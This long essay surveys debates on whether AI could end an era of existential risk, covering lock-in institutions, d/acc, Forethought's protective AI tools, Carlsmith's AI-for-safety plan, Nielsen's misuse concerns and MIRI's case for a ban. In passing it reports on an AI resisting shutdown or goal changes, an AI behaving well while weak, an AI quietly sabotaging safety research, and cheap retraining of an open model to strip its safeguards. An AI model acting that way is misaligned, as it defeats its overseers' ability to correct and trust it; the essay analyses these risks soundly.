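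An institution meant to last would need to preserve its purpose exactly. Digital copies make this fairly easy. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of error in a given place, the majority is wrong there only 0.03 per cent of the time, and with five copies, about 0.001 per cent. The institution could also store whole minds, so that people could ask them what they think of a new technology, as nobody can ask the writers of the Bible.

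An aligned superintelligence would also have to remain faithful to its purpose as it learned new things. Finnveden and colleagues are least confident in this part of the argument. They propose running a fresh copy of the original AI whenever an important decision comes up and asking it whether the current system has strayed. Several copies could receive the facts in different orders and then confer or vote. An institution whose highest priority was avoiding change could forbid new philosophy or halt technological progress altogether.

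Finally, it would have to survive. It could keep copies of everything it needed all over the Earth so that no local disaster could destroy it. It would also have to prevent anyone else from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space.

These claims are about what is feasible, and they assume that someone has solved the alignment problem. On that assumption, the three researchers are especially confident that a civilisation could last millions of years on Earth. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Others who take lock-in seriously have been cautious about it. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky called it a weak point of his case for the importance of this century and described his earlier treatment as "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought's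 *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AGI-enforced institutions among several possible sources of extremely persistent effects, but its author isn't very confident that such events will occur.

The methods that could keep an AI institution stable could preserve bad values as well as good ones. They could maintain a ban on terrible weapons or compulsory reverence for one religion, and *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. The paper expects AI institutions to last partly because pandemics can't infect software and an AI civilisation would not need humans for anything. Such an institution could therefore last even if no people were still alive.

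### Which technology should come first

In his 2003 essay, Bostrom also argued that if superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology are both coming, it would be safer for superintelligence to come first. People could use nanotechnology for war or terrorism, and a superintelligence that went well could help humanity deal with those dangers. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it unaided and then still face the risks of superintelligence. Bostrom thought that superintelligence, if feasible, would probably arrive sooner or later, so waiting would not avoid those risks. He concluded that the way to minimise overall risk seemed to be to build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

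The same reasoning applies to synthetic biology. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* describes how an aligned superintelligence might shut down dangerous research or develop countermeasures that stop a deadly infection from spreading.

Yudkowsky argued that the right order for developing two technologies depends on whether success with one makes the other easier to handle, much more than on which is more dangerous. Friendly AI would help with nanotechnology, but he couldn't see how nanotechnology would help anyone build Friendly AI. Nanotechnology might even make it harder, because the enormous computers it made possible would let people build AI with less understanding of what they were doing. By the same test, he thought enhanced human intelligence would be useful to have before AI, but he didn't expect it to arrive in time.

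The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the right order may not be worth much. Ord's figures give some idea. Take his 20 per cent chance that people who build a superintelligence lose control, and his estimate for engineered pandemics, and treat them as two dangers that humanity meets once each:

| Danger from biology without AI's help | Chance of surviving both if biology comes first | Chance if superintelligence comes first and, when it goes well, removes the biological danger | AI risk at which the advantage disappears |
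|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 (Ord) | 77% | 80% | 23% |
| 1 in 2 (for comparison) | 40% | 80% | 60% |

On Ord's numbers, the better order gains less than three percentage points, and rushing would cancel that gain if it raised the risk from AI from 20 to 23 per cent. Someone nearly as pessimistic as Alexander about a world without AI could accept far more haste, although his estimate of more than 50 per cent includes social decline as well as death. People who fully agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about whether to want it soon, because they disagree about other dangers.

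### Ending the "acute risk period"

An AI might be able to end the danger without ruling the world. In a fundraising post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2017), a research nonprofit, described a more limited plan. It argued that humanity would need a long stable period to think before choosing a long-term future, because people who make irreversible decisions in a hurry are likely to make terrible ones. To reach that stable period, someone would first have to end what MIRI called the "acute risk period".

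MIRI thought the most likely way to end the danger was a new protective technology. Developers would create it by using AGI to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. The AGI should have only the capabilities those tasks required, since every extra ability would make it harder to align. Its developers would need a clear lead over their competitors so that they had time for safety work. They would also need a detailed understanding of how their system solved problems, good security, and trustworthy leaders. MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions.

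This proposal is more modest than a permanent AI guardian. The AI helps build one thing, and people make the big decisions themselves later. But the post doesn't specify what the AI would help build. To end the danger, the technology would have to stop every careless AI developer, which a vaccine factory could not do. A technology that could do this would give its owners immense power.

By 2024, MIRI had decided that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. According to its 2024 communications strategy, its new aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It believed that nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. This doesn't contradict the earlier view of what an aligned AI could do, but MIRI had once planned for AI to end the danger and now wanted governments to stop AI development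 first.

*Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, a 2022 forum essay, presents AGI as a possible way out of the danger of nuclear war. Its author once hoped that trade, education and democracy would gradually make such a war unthinkable, but lost much of that confidence as Russia and China became more autocratic. An AGI might govern better because it would have no nation or faction of its own to favour. The author argues that anyone who wants to ban AGI should at least propose another way out.

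That is a fair demand, but the essay's case for recklessness is weak, because the gamble might kill everyone and a nuclear war probably wouldn't. A reader replied that, even on pessimistic scientific estimates, about 40 per cent of people would survive a nuclear war. That many survivors could well rebuild, which also weakens the essay's claim that nuclear wars may explain why we see no alien civilisations.

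### How powerful the AI would have to be

Yudkowsky recommended assuming that a superintelligence has something like absolute power. This assumption is cautious for a safety engineer, because a design that would be dangerous with unlimited power is a bad design. But it is the most optimistic assumption possible when estimating how much good the AI could do. Rethink Priorities suggests being sceptical of accounts that treat even human-level AI as practically all-knowing and all-powerful once many copies work together.

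Supervolcanoes are a popular but weak example of a danger that intelligence can't remove. The main global threat from a huge eruption is dust that blocks the sun and kills crops for several years. People could survive that with enough stored or synthetic food, even if nobody could prevent the eruption. Ord's estimate of the total risk from natural causes also implies that a civilisation facing no other risks would last about a million years on average.

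War between great powers is a much better example. If a war would start because neither side can trust the other to keep its word, an AI could help by acting as a neutral enforcer and guaranteeing the bargain. It could do much less about two governments that want the same territory and are willing to fight for it. Superintelligence might also make war more likely before it made it less likely. If one country were about to acquire weapons that could disarm its rivals, as Bostrom imagined, those rivals would have a strong reason to attack while they still could.

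Even if AI clearly helps, it may fall well short of ending the danger. Suppose it removed every risk in Ord's table except the unforeseen ones, and halved those. The remaining risk would be one in 60 per century, and humanity would last about 6,000 years on average.

Monitoring has the same difficulty. About 8,000 people would be willing to destroy a city, on Bostrom's guess. If each of them could build something that ends civilisation and tried once, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would miss about eight. To keep the chance of any success below 1 per cent, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. Three barriers that each stopped 99 per cent of attempts would be enough if they failed independently, because together they would let through only one in a million. But an intelligent attacker would look for a method that gets past all three.

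## The view that AI tools should be built for protection while people decide

People can defend against some attacks without a superintelligence, by filtering the air, screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing insecure software. AI already helps with some of this. Several writers therefore want specific AI applications that existing governments, companies and health services could use soon. AI would invent and advise, and people would still make the decisions. Most of these writers still expect superintelligence, but they think much of the danger will come before it does.

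### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

This view rests on the principle of differential technological development, which Bostrom based on the limits of bans in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because a few violations do little harm, but a single violation could be fatal if the ban covers machines that copy themselves in the wild.

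People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, for example, Bostrom wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

He favoured surveillance as well as early superintelligence, because surveillance makes rules easier to enforce. Some people who have since adopted his principle are much warier of both.

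### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that people should build technologies that shift the offence-defence balance towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities. He thinks these aims support each other because free societies do best when defence is easy, whereas easy attack tends to lead to war and then to rule by the strongest.

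Buterin defends each part of the idea by asking what happens without it. If people spread technology widely but don't favour defence, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. If they put the defences under central control, the central authority can itself become a danger. His example is the Covid pandemic, which research funded by several governments may have started. If they try to stop technology altogether, they lose its benefits and anyone who cheats gets ahead. He grants that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons.

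Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and a software update lets pocket testers detect the new virus. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak ends in two months without anyone having to give orders.

The filters matter because equipment that works without anyone's cooperation can make partial cooperation enough to stop an outbreak from growing. Suppose each infected person would normally infect five others. If 60 per cent of people stopped passing on the virus, the remaining 40 per cent would still infect five each, an average of two new cases for every old one, and the outbreak would keep growing. If clean air had already cut the five to two, the same cooperation would bring the average down to 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink.

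The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said his plan would suit a world with fifty years to prepare, but general AI might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. In that case, speeding up good technology wouldn't be enough, and someone would have to slow the dangerous kind.

Buterin answers that he would start with legal liability. The users, suppliers and developers of AI would pay for the damage it did. The owners of any equipment that an AI hijacked might also pay, which would give every laboratory a reason to secure its computers. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new permission each week.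 Each permission would cover every chip, so no government could exempt its own army.

This fits awkwardly with the rest of d/acc, because any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps. He expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so people would have to use the time gained to build defences.

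### Tools for knowing, coordinating and countering particular risks

Buterin is interested in technology of every kind, while *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, concentrates on AI applications. It divides them into three groups, chosen to match what a society in danger has to do: understand the problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

The tools for knowing include forecasters, fact-checkers and aids to moral reasoning. A forecaster with a strong public record could help governments that distrust each other. If one government believes its rival is a year from a decisive weapon, when the rival is really five years away, fear alone may start an arms race. A forecast both governments trusted would make that mistake less likely.

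Coordination tools help people negotiate and check that others are keeping their word. For example, a country may turn arms inspectors away because they would see military secrets unrelated to the treaty. An AI inspector could examine the whole site, report only whether the country was complying, and delete everything else. This would work only if both sides could verify the software and the host could not feed it false data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests something similar for bargaining. AI delegates could tell each other secrets that would weaken a human negotiator's position if revealed, then forget everything except the deal.

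The third group deals with particular risks, such as misaligned AI, stolen AI models and engineered pandemics. For example, when laboratories order DNA from companies that make it, an AI system could check every order for parts of a dangerous virus and stop suspicious orders before the companies make the DNA. If a virus got through anyway, other AI systems could look for early signs of an outbreak.

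Forethought suggests several ways to get such tools sooner. One is to supply data, since AI learns slowly where good examples are scarce. For example, someone who wants AI to help people avoid terrible decisions could collect a large set of known mistakes. Another is to create reliable tests, because developers can train a system automatically on anything they can score. A third is to build scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The next model may make this software obsolete, but that hardly matters if it was useful at a critical time.

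Computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research, because whoever allocates it will largely decide which fields advance. Forethought therefore wants companies and governments to agree in advance to use some of it for protective work. It also wants people to remove obstacles to adoption, for example by improving interfaces or preparing institutions to use a tool as soon as it works. Removing these obstacles may be the harder task. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already consult impartial experts but often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology.

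### Why a few months could matter

Forethought thinks people could bring important applications forward by many months or even years if they are neglected, but perhaps by only weeks or months if they are among the most profitable. It doesn't expect anyone to bring one forward by decades.

A few months can determine whether a defence arrives before the threat it counters. Suppose AI will be able to help an amateur make a pandemic virus 24 months from now, and good DNA screening will be ready in 27 months, leaving the world exposed for three months. If extra work brings the screening forward by six months, there is no gap. If the chance of catastrophe during the gap is 1 per cent per month, closing it removes about three percentage points of risk, almost as much as Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics over a century.

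The benefit depends on the race being close. If the screening were going to be two years late, gaining six months would still leave an 18-month gap. DNA companies also have to install the screening, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't.

Rapid progress would make short leads more valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. People and institutions wouldn't speed up nearly as much. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and his colleagues would have taken a much riskier course.

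### What can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems can't wait for superintelligence to solve them. They are responding to the objection that preparing for anything except misaligned AI is a waste of effort. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one will solve the other problems better than we can. They accept the objection for some problems. They see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster, and they expect nanotechnology to come late enough for AI to help with it.

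Some dangers arise too early for superintelligence to prevent them. A small group might use less advanced AI to seize a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power. The new rulers would control any later superintelligence, so it might not be able to undo the coup.

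In other cases, the opportunity to address a problem closes before the problem arrives. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how many drones their armies later build. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years.

Time lags are another reason to start now. A superintelligence might draft a good treaty in seconds, but governments could still take years to negotiate and ratify it. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen long before.

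Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. The average share is the same, but the first fifth is worth much more to a country than the last.

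The window could start closing well before then. If the value of a share grows with the square root of its size, four times the resources are worth only twice as much. A country with a probability p of winning everything would then accept any guaranteed share larger than p².

| Leading country's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Smallest share its rival would accept | Share left to bargain over |
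|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

At even odds there are many deals that both would accept. At 99 to 1 there is almost nothing to discuss.

Even a fair deal is useless if the winner of the race can ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that the two countries could make a binding agreement "in principle". They imagine that nations might one day program their automated armies to obey a treaty in a way the other side could verify. But this technology would have to exist before the race ended, so it too would have to be built before superintelligence.

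### Keeping safety work level with capability

Alignment is the one problem that nobody can leave to an aligned superintelligence, but weaker AI might help with it. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, developers use a sufficiently safe AI system to help make the next one safe, then use that one to help with its successor. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

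Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research is the most important use of AI for safety, because if AI made capability research ten times faster while people did safety research at their usual pace, safety would fall behind. AI could also help people judge how dangerous a new system is, and help rival developers agree to hold back.

Carlsmith's proposal differs from MIRI's 2017 plan, in which a single new technology would end the acute danger. He thinks the improvement could come from many small contributions by different people and systems. His proposal also differs from the view he attributes to MIRI's leaders as of 2024, that humanity should pause AI and enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment.

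Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" where AI is capable enough to transform safety work but, given reasonable precautions, unable to overpower humanity. A pause at that point might achieve more than an earlier one, because AI could work on safety throughout. But he admits that the sweet spot may not exist, or developers may rush through it. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last second.

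There are deeper reasons to doubt the plan. Developers may not be able to tell whether an AI's safety research is any good. An AI that wanted power could do excellent work on capabilities and quietly sabotage the work on safety. And any AI able to help enough might also be able to take over, in which case people would need to have aligned it already. Carlsmith takes these objections seriously but thinks it would be foolish to give up on such a powerful tool before really trying to use it.

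A reader objected that Carlsmith's simple model follows one developer, whereas humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed multiple developers in an earlier essay and had kept the model simple on purpose. The objection still matters in practice, because a careful company could spend a year on safety and achieve little if a careless one used that year to get ahead, unless the careful company shared what it learned and the careless one used it.

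It is also unclear how much effort even the careful companies would make. In its introduction to an October 2025 interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI companies say they plan to redirect AI labour to alignment and security when it matters most, but that none had committed to a particular share.

### Would the tools come anyway, and whom would they serve?

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that companies will pursue many of the best opportunities without encouragement because the market rewards them, and that later AI may make early work trivially easy to repeat. It recommends building tools that the market rewards poorly and doing work that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments. This seems right. Coding assistants have millions of customers, while a tool for inspecting treaty compliance might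 have a few dozen governments, so extra money would probably make far more difference to the inspection tool.

Another worry is that building the tools would speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks this hardly applies to tools such as a negotiation aid, which might attract a little more investment to AI but would also draw talented people away from other AI work. Automated research is a harder case, because progress in automating one field can spill over into others. People have to weigh the benefit of having such a tool sooner against what they could have done with the time lost by speeding up AI. Someone who puts a very high value on each month before superintelligence will reject some tools that other people would accept.

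Forethought prefers speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones, partly because few people object to it and anyone can start alone. Slowing a technology takes much wider agreement, since new investors can replace those who drop out. But people can also start building something dangerous without permission. Where no good defence is in sight, speeding up protective tools is a poor substitute for slowing the dangerous technology.

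The most troubling objection is that people could use the tools to do harm. Software that helps diplomats reach a secret, binding agreement could also help people plan a coup. Forethought accepts that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that commitment tools could lead to a race to extort opponents with credible threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe countries that make irreversible commitments to retaliate against an attack, even at great cost. Such a commitment might deter an enemy, but it would also remove the chance to reconsider after a false alarm. If an automatic system had controlled the torpedo on Arkhipov's submarine, he might have had no chance to refuse.

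Careful design can reduce this danger. A tool that lets citizens check what officials have done is much less useful to plotters than one that keeps their agreements secret. But even a tool that checks compliance accurately can help enforce a bad treaty, so people would still have to decide which agreements are worth enforcing.

### What people built and funded in 2026

Much of the work on tools for judgement and coordination in 2026 consisted of designs, grants and calls for proposals. In February, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt et al., 2026) proposed AI tools for public information, personal decisions, strategy and coordination. One part of the series, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), describes a service that would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine, with estimates as good as the best human forecasters'. Forethought's *Sketches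 of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes secure AI intermediaries that could handle information too sensitive for the parties to share with each other.

Some funders have since supported work of this kind. ARIA, a British government research agency, says on its *Scaling Trust* page that it is funding open-source software that would let AI agents negotiate for people and verify each other's claims. It planned to open a testing ground in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027. That delay is about as long as the leads Forethought hopes to gain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* supports research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, because the foundation expects markets to solve only some of these problems. Foresight Institute invites proposals for cooperation tools through its *Coordination and accountability* programme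 and, much like Buterin, warns against concentrating oversight in one institution.

The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning on 7 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the projects than planned. But it also invited biosecurity proposals, with a deadline in May. One funder's choices are weak evidence of a trend, but tools for better judgement have few obvious buyers and may depend heavily on grants like these. In 2025 Forethought had recommended that perhaps 30 per cent of people in the existential risk field focus on AI tools straight away.

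## The views that AI would add danger, or that intelligence is not what is missing

People who fund protective AI tools assume that AI, used well, makes the world safer on balance. Some critics think powerful AI would make the period of peril worse, even if it did exactly what its users asked. Others doubt that humanity is short of intelligence. They think we already know how to avoid many disasters, and that politics, institutions and the time it takes to build things get in the way. People often make both objections at once, but the two conflict, because if AI is slow to change the world, it will probably be slow to do serious damage as well.

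### Power for whoever wants it

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI) should focus more on how much destructive power it would give to whoever directs it than on whether it would escape human control. An obedient ASI could do enormous damage on the orders of a doomsday cult, and the victims would be little better off than if the machine had chosen the target itself.

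Nielsen imagines a cult member who asks an AI for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and passes between people who have no symptoms. An aligned AI would refuse, but he thinks such refusals are unstable. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, and experiments show whether an answer is right. Limits on what an AI may reveal depend on social agreement about which truths are too dangerous, and armies, open-source programmers and consumer companies will all draw the line in different places. So it will always be easier to build an AI without the limits than one with them. The limits can also be removed cheaply. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents.

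Some people would use such a machine. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, largely because its members were bad at carrying them out. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the skill Aum lacked.

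Nielsen asks whether nature contains "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. This is close to Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy. Nobody knows of such a recipe. Nielsen thinks people will probably find one eventually, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner, but he admits that he can't prove it and that an acquaintance he respects finds it extremely unlikely. He uses fire to show that a tiny effort can cause huge harm. Americans spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

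The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that societies fix problems as they appear. They agreed to protect the ozone layer, they can screen DNA orders, and they would have superintelligence to help them. Nielsen accepts that this works for most inventions. He even expects it to work well for AI at first, so people who worry will keep looking foolish. But he doubts that institutions could cope with a sudden jump. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

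Defenders will have superintelligence too, though, and probably more of it than any cult. Nielsen answers that they must succeed in every field, because a single field in which defence is too hard would be enough to ruin them. I think the crux is whether such a field exists. Nielsen is right if one does, but nobody has shown this.

Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something like it more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, which is one alignment technique, helped make ChatGPT polite enough for the mass market. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race to build stronger systems. He would rather people worked on governance, on slowing AI down, and on defences outside the AI companies.

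This is in tension with Nielsen's other claim that the market will always supply plenty of alignment work because companies need it to sell their products. If so, companies will soon replace a researcher who resigns, and one researcher more or fewer can't make much difference.

The researcher Steven Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence ends up in charge of everything, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen answered that alignment is one of his goals, but a secondary one that will probably always attract enough people. Unless one organisation becomes that dominant, he expects several groups to build superintelligences with conflicting aims, under governance far too weak to manage them.

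### Biology may get worse first

Some people want superintelligence soon because it could stop an engineered plague. In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, the forum writer Dickens replies that AI will be able to speed up biology well before it can stop every plague, and that the years in between will be more dangerous than now.

Dickens thinks the fatal problem is that AI advances biology as a whole, and regards leaky safeguards and careless competitors as minor problems. In 2026, a scientist who wanted to kill everyone could not do it because nobody understands enough biology to design the pathogen. Dickens guesses that humanity would reach that point within a hundred years without AI. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, the scientist could succeed by 2036 even if every AI refused to help, because the necessary knowledge would be widely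 known by then.

According to Dickens, the offence-defence balance is irrelevant to this argument, because the risk goes from roughly zero to something above zero whichever side has the advantage. That overstates the case, since the balance largely determines how far the risk rises. One commenter also disputes that the risk started near zero, suspecting that a state with perhaps $100 million could have built a world-ending pathogen decades ago and that none wanted to. On that view, the danger depends on how much AI helps terrorists.

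A superintelligence could end biological risk, but only by making it impossible for people to misuse what they know. Dickens thinks it would have to control all biological science to do this, and perhaps everything else. Keeping the dangerous period short therefore means moving very quickly from AI that helps scientists to AI that controls them. That leaves hardly any time to solve alignment, so an AI takeover is most likely in the futures where biological risk is lowest.

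How much this argument proves depends on whether we count risk per year or in total. Dickens concedes that biological risk in 2036 with AI might be no higher than in 2126 without it. If humanity has to go through the dangerous period anyway, getting through it quickly could be safer even if each year is riskier. But Dickens points out that people need time to notice new dangers and pass laws, and AI may not speed that up. The argument therefore seriously weakens the claim that rushing AI would make us safer from plagues in the next decade, but it doesn't settle whether rushing would raise or lower the total risk.

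One commenter on the essay would steer AI towards monitoring, by collecting the right data and building systems that can only look for biological threats. Another pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, and argued that even a small head start lets defenders repair the flaws it finds. That works for software because a company can send the same patch to millions of machines, but a vaccine needs factories, nurses and willing patients. Even a commenter who accused Dickens of using biology as a pretext for banning AI thought the United States was less prepared for a pandemic than before Covid.

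### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares want to stop all development of superintelligence for now. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", a condition quoted in a Lawfare review.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay that both men reviewed, gives the reasoning. Developers grow an AI by training it, and they cannot choose its goals precisely or read them off afterwards. Training tends to produce rough substitutes for the intended goal. Evolution, for example, favoured people who ate well, and left us with a taste for sugar and fat that served us badly once we invented junk food. An AI that can finish long, difficult tasks must also be good at getting round obstacles, and people who might switch it off or change its goals are obstacles.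 Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals. MIRI concludes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill us without malice, as builders kill weeds on a construction site.

MIRI thinks engineers can't make advanced AI safe the way they normally make dangerous machines safe, by failing and trying again. An AI too weak to seize power has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its behaviour reveals little about what a stronger one would do. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments step in aggressively. Critics who expect gradual progress reject the idea that there is only one try, because many slightly weaker systems would come first. The two sides disagree about whether practice on those systems would carry over to one that could seize power.

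MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", which means tracking the relevant chips, confining advanced AI work to monitored sites and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, says the proposals in the book it reviews would forbid anyone to own more than eight top-end chips without oversight and would have an international coalition destroy rogue data centres.

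In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a reckless government might break a ban if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But a government that expected certain death would have nothing to gain. Their treaty therefore needs little goodwill between rivals, but it needs the major powers to share that expectation, which many AI experts reject. They would accept military force against any country that still went ahead.

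Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the ban to be permanent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* also says that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They suggest that a delay of eighty years might well be enough. They differ from Nielsen in that a reliable method of alignment would remove their main reason for a ban but leave most of his worries in place.

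Defenders of AI reply that the world isn't safe without it. Excluding unaligned AI, the risks in Ord's table come to about 7 per cent per century, or roughly 6 per cent over eighty years. Anyone who believes MIRI's 90 per cent would readily accept that risk, but it is too high for someone who thinks AI would probably go well anyway and that eighty years of research would improve the odds only slightly.

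### Clever machines in a slow world

All these warnings assume that superintelligence would transform the world quickly. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), thinks this assumption rests on confusing two meanings of "intelligence", skill at thinking and the ability to achieve goals. The ability to achieve goals also depends on tools, energy and other people.

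Vinding points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would go no faster and our power stations would produce no more electricity. Cleverer people could improve the machines, but physics limits how much. Many engines and generators already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physically possible, so nobody can double their efficiency more than two or three times. Computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth slowed slightly. He compares the sudden arrival of one machine that outclasses the rest of civilisation to a Bugatti appearing in the Stone Age.

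The distinction is useful, but the efficiency of engines is a poor guide to what AI could do about existential risk, because better vaccines and treaties need little or no extra energy. Vinding's argument also counts against the pessimists, since a machine that can't outperform the whole economy can't easily conquer it. He also expects people to build specialised software to contain any machine that tries.

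In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect change to be slow. They distinguish new AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the long process by which people and organisations learn to use those products. Better methods can arrive suddenly, but benefits and harms come mainly from use, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to spread over decades, as it did with electricity.

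For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who only replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

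Progress is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the problem. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers couldn't let them learn by crashing, whereas an AI can master chess in hours by playing against itself.

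Some of this is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Still, a programmer can run code immediately and undo a mistake, which nobody can do with a new drug. In later posts, they argued that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts, and asked whether AI could even slow science down. If there is no such threshold, AI will not suddenly end the period of danger either.

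Slow adoption of AI may be less reassuring than some people think, because it could delay protection more than attack. A hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and satisfy a regulator, while a terrorist does none of this. Attackers would still face obstacles, since they too need practical skills that nobody has written down. Aum Shinrikyo struggled for years to use weapons it already had.

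In reply to the general point about bottlenecks, MIRI grants that a car 100 times faster would not make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. But it argues that engineers who can't run many tests, such as the designers of space probes, plan carefully and simulate first, and that a mind thinking thousands of times faster than ours could do the same for every project. MIRI means this as a warning, though it is just as good an argument for hoping that AI will build defences quickly.

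### Who would pay, and who would hold the controls

Even after a defence has been developed, someone has to pay for it. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that safety from existential risk is a global public good, so everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed. Even the largest country bears only a fraction of the risk, and each country would rather leave the expense to others. Much of the harm would also fall on people who aren't yet born and can't vote.

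A defence that cost $300 billion and spared the world $1 trillion in expected losses would be well worth its cost to humanity as a whole. But a country that received 15 per cent of the benefit would gain only $150 billion, so it wouldn't pay for it alone. More intelligence would not change that calculation if it only confirmed that the defence works.

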